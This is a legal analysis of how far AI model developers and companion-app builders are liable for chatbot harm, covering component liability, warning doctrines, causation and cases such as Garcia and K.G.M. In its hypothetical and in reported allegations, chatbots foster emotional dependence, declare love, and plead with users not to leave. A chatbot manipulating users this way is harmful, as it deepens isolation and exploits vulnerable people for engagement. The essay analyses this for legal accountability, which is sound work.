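In this invented example, B's app causes $3 million of harm a year, half from the affection that a companion setting would have reduced and half from the pleading farewell. The table estimates how much of this harm M could be liable for under different facts, before any damages are split with B.

| Facts | Harm M could be liable for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
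| M rents B its standard model and knows that B runs a companion app | $1.5 million | The missing setting is a defect in M's model. M had no part in the farewell. |
| M offered the setting and disclosed the growing affection, but B left the setting off | None | The model is probably sound, and M had no part in the app's design. |
| B fine-tunes the model on its own examples, using M's automated service | $1.5 million | M follows B's specifications, and the setting is still missing. |
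| M's engineers work with B to tune the model to hold on to users who say goodbye | $3 million | M substantially participated in the design that produced the pleading. |
| M's staff investigate the farewell, realise that it harms users, and then give B tailored support | Up to $3 million | M may have aided and abetted B. |

Knowing how a buyer will use a product does not by itself make the seller liable. In *Kellar v. Inductotherm* (1978), which the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted at length, a company sold a furnace to a foundry and knew how the foundry planned to install it. The installation left an open pit around the furnace, and a worker fell in. The *Kellar* court overturned the jury's verdict against the furnace company because the foundry had created the danger. Likewise, M's knowledge that B sells companionship does not by itself make M liable.

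Knowledge matters more when M knows something B does not. *The Buck Stops Here* describes an exception under which a supplier with superior knowledge of the risks of a particular use may lose its protection. M risks losing its protection this way because it did not share its testers' findings about growing affection.

If B uploads several thousand affectionate dialogues for custom fine-tuning and M's machines process them automatically, M is building to order. But M is helping to design B's product if its engineers choose the examples or suggest training on the conversations that lasted longest. Courts have traditionally held suppliers liable even for parts built to a customer's design if they knew the design was unreasonably dangerous, so M could be liable for fulfilling a request to train the model to make users feel guilty for leaving.

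Offering a safety setting for companion apps probably would not make M liable for B's app. M's lawyers might worry that the setting looks like a component designed for B's product, but M would offer it to every companion app, and the user would still have to prove that integrating it made B's app defective. A setting that makes the chatbot less clingy is unlikely to do that. If a court treated the setting as participation in B's design, it would be holding M liable for adding the safeguard whose absence made its model defective.

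Joint engineering has the largest effect on the developer's liability, but only if it is connected to the injury. M's engineers could spend months helping B with its payment system without making M responsible for the farewell. Under § 5, integrating the model must have made the app defective.

These amounts also depend on the earlier finding that the missing setting was a defect. If the comfort that lonely users would lose raised the setting's cost to $1.6 million, M's model would pass the risk-utility test. M would then owe nothing on the original facts, and the user's lawyers would need evidence of participation or actual knowledge to hold M liable.

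### Goldman's warning

In a blog post about *Garcia*, Goldman asked whether any firm that offers a language model for others to build on could now be strictly liable for whatever harm results. He thought such liability would push developers to sell only their own apps and stop letting other companies extend their models, which would concentrate the industry further. He said he did not know enough about product liability to judge how novel the ruling was.

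Part of what he fears has long been the law. A component maker is liable when its own part is defective, as *Jimenez* held for window manufacturers, and *Garcia* did not change that. The ruling went further by allowing a claim against Google for participating in another company's product, but Garcia had to allege much more than the supply of a model for that claim to proceed. She alleged that Google had originally built the model, contributed technology to the app and run it on tailored infrastructure. Conway said that similarity to published technology would not have been enough. A developer that sells the same API to everyone could cite the order in its own defence.

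The order also binds no other judge and carries little weight in other courts, because it is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations in a case that has since settled.

Goldman has a better point about the cloud services. If a judge elsewhere adopted that part of the reasoning, a developer that hosts its model would face more liability than one that only publishes it. This would discourage hosting, even though only the host can monitor an app and cut it off. Conway's test for aiding and abetting, under which Google's help counted because it was tailored to one customer, would be a more sensible limit for participation too.

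There is a separate dispute over whether the rule should protect suppliers when the firm that built the product cannot pay. *The Buck Stops Here* treats a builder's inability to pay as a risk in most product cases and warns against suing a supplier just because it has money. A California appeals court took a different view in *Johnson v. United States Steel* (2015), noting that a component supplier may be the only firm in the chain that an injured person can reach. The user's lawyers could quote that against M if B had no money, but they would still need to prove that the model was defective or that M took part.

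### The claims against Microsoft

First County Bank's suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams is now the main test of a claim against a model developer's business partner. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. It was the first wrongful-death suit over an AI chatbot to name Microsoft, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

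The bank alleges that the chatbot deepened Soelberg's emotional dependence on it while turning him against the people around him. It allegedly told him that it "loved him" (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). Most of the claims concern OpenAI's design choices. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Kang's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son* (2025) describes Microsoft as an equity stakeholder in OpenAI.

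This theory differs from Garcia's. Approving a release is not supplying a component, so § 5 does not obviously apply. The bank could try to add a component claim, because Microsoft has provided much of OpenAI's cloud computing, but that claim would depend on the weakest part of Conway's reasoning. An aiding-and-abetting claim would fit the allegation better, though it would be hard to prove, because knowing that a company rushed its tests is not the same as knowing that its product is defective. It also matters whether OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the release or only told it the date, since a partner whose consent was required had far more control over the risk.

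No reported ruling had addressed Microsoft's liability by early December 2026. Judge Seeborg's April ruling decided only whether the federal suit by Soelberg's own estate could proceed alongside the bank's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the judge in the state cases was only beginning to plan the litigation in July.

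*Garcia* remains the leading chatbot decision on a supplier's liability for another firm's app, and the court decided it before the parties had produced evidence. The bank's lawyers will need Microsoft's internal records of the 2024 release, including those that show who saw the test results and whether anyone at Microsoft could have stopped the release.

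## Deciding whether the developer can rely on the app builder to warn users

Even if M's model is soundly designed, the user's lawyers can claim that M failed to warn. They will argue that M should have told the people who would talk to the model every night about the growing affection its testers had seen. M will reply that it had no contact with those people and that warning them was B's job.

Two rules sometimes allow a supplier to leave the warning to someone else. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device may meet its duty by warning the doctor who prescribes it. The sophisticated intermediary rule applies to other goods and lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn users if that is reasonable. Judge Conway did not apply either rule in *Garcia*, so M and the user would have to argue from cases about drugs, vaccines and asbestos.

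### Why a drug maker can warn the doctor

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), a decision by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, which doctors used for arthritis, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Sterling had added the risk to the product cards it gave doctors in 1960, but the jury could have found that doctors rarely looked at them. The company did not write to all doctors until January 1963, a month after she stopped taking the drug.

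The court upheld an $80,000 judgment against the company. It reasoned that a doctor who knew about the risk and its symptoms would have an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially if it developed slowly. So the phrase first appeared as a reason for holding a drug company liable for not warning doctors.

Later courts used it mainly to explain why drug companies need not also warn patients. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), the Fifth Circuit explained that a doctor knows both the drug and the patient, weighs the benefits against the dangers, and makes a choice for that particular patient. The patient cannot get the drug without that choice. In *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia listed other common reasons: patients rely on their doctor's judgement, drug makers have trouble reaching patients, and direct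 warnings might interfere with treatment.

The court in *Reyes* held Wyeth liable because it should have known that clinics gave its polio vaccine to everyone who came, with no doctor considering each child. Anita Reyes caught polio after a public health nurse gave her the vaccine at a Texas clinic, and the jury found that the vaccine had caused it. Wyeth had put a warning in the package it sold to the state health department, but the warning never reached her parents. The court held that Wyeth had to warn the family or make sure the health department did. It followed *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), in which the Ninth Circuit had said that a maker could also meet this duty by requiring its buyer to give the warning.

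Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third)* has the same structure. The maker must give reasonable warnings to the health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient if it knows or has reason to know that those providers will not be in that position.

### Courts that limited or rejected the rule

In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Massachusetts's highest court refused to apply the rule to birth control pills, though it indicated that the rule would apply to prescription drugs generally. Women usually chose the pill themselves and might see a doctor about it only once a year, and the maker could easily put a warning in the packet.

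In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey limited the defence for makers that market directly to patients, as Wyeth had marketed its contraceptive implant Norplant to women. The court thought the defence rested on "images of health care that no longer exist", from a time when companies aimed all their sales efforts at doctors.

West Virginia's highest court went further in *Karl* and rejected the learned intermediary rule altogether. The case arose when Nancy Gellner died on her third day of taking a drug her doctor had prescribed. Spending on consumer drug advertising had risen from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, and doctors complained that patients now asked for particular drugs. The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* objects that consumer advertising was not at issue in the case.

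The state's legislature reversed the decision in 2016. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Update West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) counts West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt the rule. According to Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy*, the statute follows the restatement but leaves out the exceptions. However, the statute's text, the West Virginia Legislature's *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, protects only sellers of prescription drugs and medical devices, and it assumes that a health-care provider is in a position to reduce the risk. M could not use it as a defense against a user who never saw a clinician.

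### When a supplier can rely on a knowledgeable buyer

M has a better chance with the sophisticated intermediary rule, which comes from comment n to section 388 of the older restatement. The Supreme Court of California adopted the rule in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, developed a fatal cancer after handling Johns-Manville cement pipe that contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products, and argued that it did not need to warn a buyer that knew so much about asbestos.

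The court required the supplier to prove that it had warned the buyer about the specific danger, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of it. The supplier must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Both requirements apply whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability.

Special Electric had not proved that Johns-Manville knew crocidolite was much more harmful than other types of asbestos. Johns-Manville had a research department and had known since the 1930s that asbestos was harmful, but one of Special Electric's own salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Special Electric also had not shown that it was relying on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The court reinstated the jury's verdict, which put 18% of the fault on Special Electric and 49% on Johns-Manville.

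M's position on the growing affection is similar. B knows that companion chatbots make people attached, since that is what it sells, but M's testers had found something more specific, which M did not tell B. M could argue that B should have noticed, because B stores every conversation. But the court split on whether it is enough that a buyer should have known of a danger. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, dissenting in part, thought that a supplier that gives no warning should have to know that its buyer is actually aware of the danger, because warning a direct customer imposes almost no burden.

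The majority's looser standard probably does not protect M either. B could see from its logs that affection was increasing, but not whether the model, the persona or the user was the cause. M would also struggle to show actual reliance, because it could not have been counting on B to pass on a finding that B had never received.

M does not need to tell B about the pleading farewell, since B wrote the instruction and measured its effect.

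#### What makes reliance reasonable

If M had told B everything, a court applying *Webb* would consider how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly. The buyer's own legal duty to warn may give the supplier some reason to expect a warning, but the supplier cannot ignore known facts suggesting that the buyer might not give one.

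*Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), which the court discussed, shows reliance working well. A maker of ski bindings knew that its bindings did not release properly with some boots. It had no practical way to warn individual skiers, but it told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots. The shop could then warn skiers and also treat the boots before anyone skied in them.

Direct warnings are more practical for M than for most suppliers. A firm that sells material by the tank truck does not know who will use it and cannot contact them. M does not know the user's name, but its model writes every message the user reads. In her partial dissent in *Webb*, Cantil-Sakauye suggested that information technology might allow suppliers to identify and reach people at risk. M could add a notice after a certain number of messages or, as the court in *Davis* proposed, require its customers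 to display one.

If M inserted its own notice, a message from a company the user has never heard of might be confusing in the middle of a love scene, and M would be changing the products of customers who had already warned their users adequately. Requiring customers to display a notice avoids both problems, but M would have to check whether they complied.

### Three app builders

#### The romantic companion app

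Hardly any of the reasons for the learned intermediary rule apply to B. It holds eight months of the user's conversations, but nobody at B reads them to decide whether a romantic chatbot is good for this person. Anyone who pays can subscribe. Users choose the product themselves, like the women in *MacDonald*, and learn about it from the firm's own marketing, as in *Perez*. B most resembles the Texas clinic in *Reyes*, though B earns a monthly fee and the clinic did not.

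Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, reach a similar conclusion about medical chatbots. If the AI works behind a doctor, the learned intermediary rule may still protect the developer. If it advises patients directly, the reason for that protection disappears and the developer owes its duty to the patient. They cite a survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication as a result.

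Their second category leaves out the question that matters to M, because they write as though nobody stands between the developer and the patient. B stands between them, but not as a doctor. The better reading is that B's presence does not bring back the learned intermediary rule, and that M has to meet the more demanding test in *Webb*.

#### The therapy app

Suppose an app builder uses M's model in a therapy app that patients can get only through a clinician, who assesses each patient, reads the conversations and can end the treatment. This is close to the situation the rule assumes. In one respect, the rule suits relational harm better than it suits most drug injuries, because dependence can take months to develop. A clinician who knows the signs has time to notice that a patient is up half the night talking to the app and has stopped mentioning friends.

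Several writers doubt that a clinician can play this role with an AI system. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that the rule assumes a doctor can evaluate the product, but a language model can produce a convincing fake citation that a busy doctor is unlikely to catch. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls the rule a useful analogy that becomes strained when an individual clinician cannot verify how the system behaves. These objections are strong when the danger is a wrong dose but weaker when it is dependence, because a clinician can judge whether a patient is becoming isolated without understanding why the model wrote what it did.

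The supervision has to be real, though. Xu imagines a clinic whose chatbot assesses patients' risk of suicide. Staff review its assessments only above a certain risk level, and they accept 99% of those that say "low risk". Xu would treat such a system as effectively unsupervised. *Reyes* supports this view, since Wyeth had to see that families received a warning even though the polio vaccine was legally a prescription drug.

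A clinician who does not know about the chatbot does not count either. Sewell Setzer's therapist allegedly did not know he was using Character.AI. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that clinicians ask every patient about chatbot use, noting that patients mention a comparable habit, taking some kinds of complementary medicine, only about a third of the time. Asking would help patients, but it would not give M a defence, because M would not have warned that therapist.

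M's warning also has to pass from M to the firm that built the therapy app, and then from that firm to the clinicians. If the app is not a prescription product, M may have to rely on the rule in *Webb* for both steps.

A more adventurous argument is that the AI itself could be the learned intermediary. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) raises this possibility for systems that recommend drugs directly to patients, since they may know more than the patient does. But the rule also exists because the doctor owes the patient a duty and can be held liable for malpractice. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that malpractice standards do not apply to algorithms without a professional licence, and that no court has yet said what a reasonable AI system would do. Treating the chatbot as the intermediary would relieve one company of its duty to warn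 without giving that duty to anyone a patient could sue.

#### The talking toy

A toy maker that puts M's model in a stuffed bear can easily warn users by printing something on the box. It also earns most of its money when the toy is sold, so it has less reason than B to keep a child talking. But it may know nothing about language models, even if it knows a lot about choking hazards. If so, M could not claim that the toy maker already knew the danger, and would have to explain it in detail.

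The warning on the box goes to a parent, but the child is the one at risk and may talk to the bear alone in a bedroom. A parent can act as a gatekeeper only with specific information. Wyeth argued that Anita Reyes's mother had accepted the risk of the vaccine by signing a form, and the court answered that nobody can accept a risk they do not know about. "May encourage your child to prefer it to other children" would be much more useful to a parent than "Contains AI", though probably no toy maker wants to print it. If M knows that the toy maker's draft warning omits this risk, M's reliance on the toy maker looks unreasonable.

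### Trusting a builder that earns money from attachment

Comment n recognises that a buyer may withhold a warning that would make its own product less attractive. Nearly every manufacturer has that incentive to some degree, and doctors also earn money from appointments, so a financial incentive alone cannot rule out reliance. B is different because the purpose of the warning conflicts with its business. A good warning about dependence makes some of the most loyal subscribers leave, and B had already chosen a farewell message because it kept people online longer.

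M is poorly placed to complain about this, because it earns more API fees when users become attached. A court should not assume that M would write a franker warning than B would. But M's incentive makes it harder to believe that M left the matter to B because it trusted B's judgement.

Invented figures can show how much B's reliability matters. Suppose a clear notice seen by every user would prevent one of the five injuries a year that come from the model's affection, avoiding $300,000 in harm. M would spend $100,000 a year to show users the notice directly. If M only tells B, and there is a 20% chance that B passes the warning on, a direct notice would avoid another $240,000 in harm on average, so M should not rely on B. If the chance is 80%, a direct notice would avoid only another $60,000, so relying on B is reasonable. The two options are equal when the chance is about two in three. No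 court requires this calculation, but comment n does balance the size of the risk against the burden of warning people directly.

M can find out roughly where B falls by asking to see its warning screens or reading its system prompt. A claim for aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, but under this test the court would ask what a reasonable supplier would have known about its buyer. Not having looked is therefore a weaker excuse for M's ignorance here.

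The user's lawyers need to be careful with this argument, because proving that B would have buried any warning could help M contest causation. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), which Xu describes, the California Supreme Court let a patient prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. If a court applied that test here, M could argue that its failure to warn B made no difference. The lawyers should therefore plead mainly that M had to warn users itself or make B do so.

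### What the developer should pass on

In *Sterling Drug*, warning the doctor was useful because the doctor could then recognise the symptoms and act. The app builder likewise needs information that lets it recognise signs of harm and act, and the sentence "users may form attachments" does not provide it.

| What M tells B | What B can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model grows more affectionate in long conversations, with scores by length | Start fresh conversations more often, or instruct the model not to declare love |
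| Which personas M tested, and that it did not test months of stored memory | Test its own persona and memory before launch |
| Signs of dependence, such as lengthening sessions and lost friendships | Look for them in its logs and warn those users |
| The ages of the people M had in mind when it tested the model | Check ages, or keep minors out |
| What changed in a new version of the model | Repeat its tests before switching |

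Developers publish some of this in system cards, the safety reports they release with a model. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of a set of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. This gap suggests that a warning written for one version of a model can be badly wrong for the next, even if the model's name stays the same.

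B can use a percentage of this kind to compare models, but not to predict how the model will behave as a romantic partner with a long memory. B can't learn this from public benchmarks either. CoMPASS, for example, stops after 12 exchanges. Only M can say what its own testers saw in longer conversations.

How M delivers the information also matters. B may miss a finding deep inside a long system card, just as Maxine Cornish's doctors may never have read the product cards. M has an account for each customer and knows which ones run companion apps, so it could write to them directly, as the makers of Aralen eventually did. Writing directly would also give M a record of what it told B and when, which Special Electric lacked.

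Information about minors needs the same care. M's contract may forbid use by children, but companies that make companion apps with weak age checks, or toys, can't learn from that ban how the model behaves when a child talks to it.

### Why a warning does not excuse a defective design

Both rules concern the duty to warn. In *Webb*, the jury found Special Electric liable for failure to warn but not for defective design, and a jury could as easily find M liable for defective design but not for failure to warn. Even if M told B everything and B showed every user a clear notice, a user could still claim that the model was defective because it lacked a companion setting.

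Under the restatement's commentary, a safer design is generally preferable to a warning that leaves a significant risk in place. In the invented figures, for example, the affection causes five injuries a year, costing $1.5 million, and the notice prevents one. The setting would prevent the other four, avoiding $1.2 million in harm at a cost of $1 million, so leaving it out still fails the risk-utility test. M would have a better argument if the notice prevented two injuries, because the setting would then avoid only $0.9 million in harm.

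Notices may well do less than that. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, argues in a 2026 article on AI health tools that a disclaimer may not be enough when a product's design invites the use the disclaimer warns against. If the AI contradicts its terms of use during a conversation, plaintiffs may argue that the AI cancelled the disclaimer. B's app has an extreme form of this problem, because a user could read that the chatbot is only software and then have it beg them not to leave.

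## Proving causation and dividing the damages

A user who proves that M's model and B's app were defective still has to show that either one caused the injury. B will point out that many 19-year-olds who have never used a companion app leave university and harm themselves. M will add that if a chatbot did contribute, the problem was what B built. The user has to answer these arguments separately for each firm before a jury decides how much each one owes.

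### Whether the design can cause the injury

When an injury has many possible causes, lawyers separate general causation, which is whether a product can cause that kind of harm in people at all, from specific causation, which is whether it harmed this person. Judge Carolyn Kuhl explained the difference in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on expert witnesses in the litigation over addictive platforms. An expert on general causation doesn't have to know anything about the plaintiff or show that the product is the only possible cause. An expert on specific causation has to know how much the plaintiff used the product and what else was going on in the plaintiff's life.

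The platforms wanted Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' general experts, partly for failing to separate the effect of an app's design from the effect of its posts. She refused to exclude them as a group, relying on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge had rejected the son's experts because no study tied diesel exhaust to that cancer. An appeals court reversed, holding that experts may combine several kinds of evidence and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose because the research is unfinished.

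*Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), which the platforms cited, shows the limits of that tolerance. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear an expert's opinion that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The expert had relied on one trial, although its investigators had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and had ignored other human studies that found no link.

The user's expert could easily make the same mistake. The randomised trials of chatbots measured attachment, loneliness and time in the app, not hospital admissions, and Kirk and colleagues found that a warm manner did no measurable damage to people's emotional health. An expert who cited their trial for the rise in attachment but omitted that result would be open to challenge. The expert would be safer building the opinion in steps: warmth raises attachment, pleading prolongs sessions, people who spend longer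 with a chatbot see less of other people, and isolation raises the risk of self-harm. Each step has some support, although nobody has tested the whole sequence.

The platforms also complained that the expert Gary Goldfield had lumped every platform and every kind of mental harm together. Kuhl treated this as a criticism of his conclusions and left the platforms to raise it with the jury. Federal judges may be stricter. In a federal case about acetaminophen in pregnancy, the judge excluded experts who had analysed autism and attention-deficit disorder together, and Kuhl declined to follow that decision. A judge in Los Angeles might therefore admit an expert who testifies only that "companion chatbots" cause dependence, but that testimony would not help separate the effects of M's training from those of B's prompt.

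### Whether it caused this injury

The traditional test of specific causation is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If the user would have been hospitalized anyway, B's farewell was not a cause. California juries instead decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The state's Supreme Court preferred this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) because the older jury instruction tended to make jurors look for the cause nearest in time. A substantial factor has to be more than trivial, but it need not be the only or main cause. Conduct usually still fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it.

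The but-for and substantial-factor tests can give different results when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. Under a strict but-for test, each person who lit a fire could escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. M and B could try the same defence, with B arguing that the model's affection alone would have isolated the user and M arguing that the pleading alone would have done so. Courts don't accept this defence in the fire case, and the substantial-factor test gives a jury a simple way to reject it.

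M has a better argument. The user faults M for never offering a companion setting, so the jury has to decide whether B would have switched one on. Given why B chose its farewell, a jury could well conclude that B would have left the setting off, in which case M's omission changed nothing. The user's lawyers should therefore argue that a reasonable developer would have turned the setting on by default for any customer that described itself as a companion app, so that B would have had to deliberately turn it off.

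Failure to warn raises a similar problem. Kuhl considered it in November 2025, when Meta and YouTube asked her to throw out a young woman's claims before trial. Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference to the woman, known as K.G.M., because she had not read Instagram's terms of service. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl replied that K.G.M. was asking for large, prominent warnings, not more text in the terms. K.G.M.'s mother had also testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. Parents don't control a 19-year-old's phone in that way, so the user in the example would need other evidence, such as messages in which they talked about cutting down.

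#### Statistics and the individual

Population figures are rarely enough to establish what caused one person's crisis. Suppose that ten in every 100,000 people like B's users would have a comparable crisis in a year without the app, and that using it raises the number to eleven. The chance that the app caused any particular user's crisis is then one in eleven, or about 9%, well short of the "more likely than not" standard that a civil plaintiff must meet.

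If the app adds 20 crises to the same ten among people who spend several hours a night on it, the chance that it caused a given crisis in that group is two in three. How long a user spends on the app may therefore matter more to causation than the average risk across B's million users. The calculation counts only additional crises, so it leaves out people who would have had a crisis anyway but had a worse one because of the app.

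#### Existing vulnerability

People who turn to a companion app are often lonely or unwell already, and defendants will argue that these conditions are the real cause of the harm. The law holds a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person liable for the whole injury, even if a sturdier person would have been unharmed. If the person was already ill and the defendant made the illness worse, the defendant owes damages only for the worsening.

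Kuhl gave the example of a woman who becomes too depressed to leave her house after an employer wrongfully fires her during her divorce. Jurors have to separate the two causes as best they can, and Kuhl thought separating the effects of an app's design from those of its content was the same sort of task.

However, a jury should not count the user's vulnerability twice. If $400,000 of the user's $2 million loss would have happened anyway, the jury should subtract that amount before it assigns percentages of fault. It should not also raise the user's share because the user was lonely, since vulnerability is not fault. Even failing to stop using the app is weak evidence of fault if the app's design made stopping difficult.

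#### Suicide as an intervening act

An intervening act is an event between the defendant's conduct and the injury that may end the defendant's responsibility. Courts traditionally treated suicide this way because the person chose it. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made an exception where the defendant's negligence had caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse. The court was readier to impose liability on someone who had meant to cause serious distress. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised.

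A chatbot company will cite *Nally*, since its product, like the counsellors in that case, is not a therapist. The comparison is weak if the chatbot's design made the person worse, because the family in *Nally* mainly argued that the counsellors should have done more to help. Families can also argue that a suicide does not end a firm's responsibility when the risk of suicide is what made the design careless. That argument depends on what the firm knew, so a record of testers discussing suicidal users would help a family far more than a general finding that users grow fond of the chatbot.

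The user in the example survived, but M and B could likewise argue that the self-harm was a free choice. The user's lawyers would respond by pointing to the preceding months, when the sessions grew longer and the user lost touch with friends.

### The records that decide causation

Neither firm holds everything the user needs, which is a good reason to sue both firms, or at least to demand documents from both.

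| Record | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | B; M for as long as it keeps API traffic; perhaps the user's phone | Whether the harm followed the chatbot's behaviour or came before it |
| The model version the user talked to | M, or B if it runs its own copy of an open-weight model | What the model does without B's prompt |
| Dated versions of the system prompt | B; M may have copies in its logs | When the pleading started |
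| A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature | B | How the farewell changed behaviour, and what B knew |
| Pre-release tests and post-training records | M | What M knew about growing affection |
| Medical, university and phone records | The user, doctors and the university | Earlier illness and other causes |

The dates are often the most important evidence. If the user was already missing lectures and avoiding friends before subscribing, both firms have a strong defence. If B introduced the plea in the fourth month and the user's sessions doubled in the fifth, the case against B is much stronger. Replaying the user's goodbyes can show that B's instruction produced the pleas, but showing how the pleas affected the user requires the logs and evidence of the user's life outside the app.

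Usage data can also help a defendant. At K.G.M.'s trial, YouTube said its records showed that she had spent about one minute a day on its short-video feed since the feature began (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). Meta stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The absence of an app from a therapist's notes proves little if the therapist never asked about it, as allegedly happened with Sewell Setzer.

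A firm cannot prove that it had no involvement just by saying so in writing. Before K.G.M.'s trial, Meta asked Kuhl to dismiss several affiliated companies, arguing that only Meta Platforms operated Instagram, and offered its own answers to written questions as proof. Kuhl kept them in the case because California does not let a party use such answers in its own favour, and nothing showed that the person who had verified them knew the facts. M, or an investor that denies helping to build an app, should expect to produce a witness whom the user's lawyers can question.

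### What AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the model to declare love and that the model did it by itself. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. It took effect in January 2026.

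The law still allows every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. So neither M nor B may defend itself by saying that the chatbot acted on its own, but M may blame B's system prompt, and B may argue that M trained the chatbot to flatter people. Both may argue that the user's troubles had another cause.

The permitted and forbidden arguments will be hard to separate in practice because they can rest on the same facts. M may offer evidence that no engineer intended or expected the declarations of love, since the statute allows evidence about foreseeability, but M's lawyer may not argue that M is not responsible because the behaviour emerged by itself. Even the foreseeability argument would probably fail, because M's testers had noticed the affection before release.

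TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill came close to strict liability because it removed arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. That objection is mostly wrong, because amendments expressly preserve a defendant's other defences, according to the official analysis of the final bill, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). TechNet also complained, correctly, that the bill gave courts no help in comparing the fault of several firms behind one AI system, so M and B will have to rely on California's general rules.

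According to the legislature's analysis of AB 316, no court had yet tested the autonomy defence, so the bill's main effect may be to spare plaintiffs from having to rebut it. The analysis gives an example similar to a dispute between a model developer and an app builder. A software company skips safety tests on a navigation system, a self-driving car using it hits a pedestrian, and the company blames the carmaker for leaving out a manual override. AB 316 would still allow the company to make that argument.

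### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

The first jury to decide whether an addictive design had caused a mental injury heard a case about social media, not chatbots. K.G.M., then 20, told jurors she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and was on social media "all day long" as a child. She blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters for compulsive use that worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance.

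She had sued four companies. Snap and TikTok settled before trial, and Meta and YouTube went before a jury in Los Angeles. Her claims were negligence and negligent failure to warn, not strict product liability. Under the jury instructions quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, jurors could hold a company liable only for a design feature or the way its platform operated, not for showing or recommending other people's posts. The company's negligence also had to be a substantial factor in her harm.

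#### The evidence and the verdict

The plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on Meta's and Google's own documents. One Meta document read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A former therapist testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood", as CBS News reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The companies pointed to abuse and conflict at home, trouble at school and learning disabilities, and suggested she had used their platforms to cope.

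The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and returned its verdict on 25 March 2026. It completed a separate *Verdict Form* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2026) for each company and answered all seven questions, which covered design, knowledge, warnings and causation, against both. K.G.M.'s lawyers said ten jurors sided with her and two with the companies, according to *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (Yuan, 2026). A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve votes.

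| | Share | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 70% | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | 100% | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

The punitive damages required a further finding, by clear and convincing evidence, that each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

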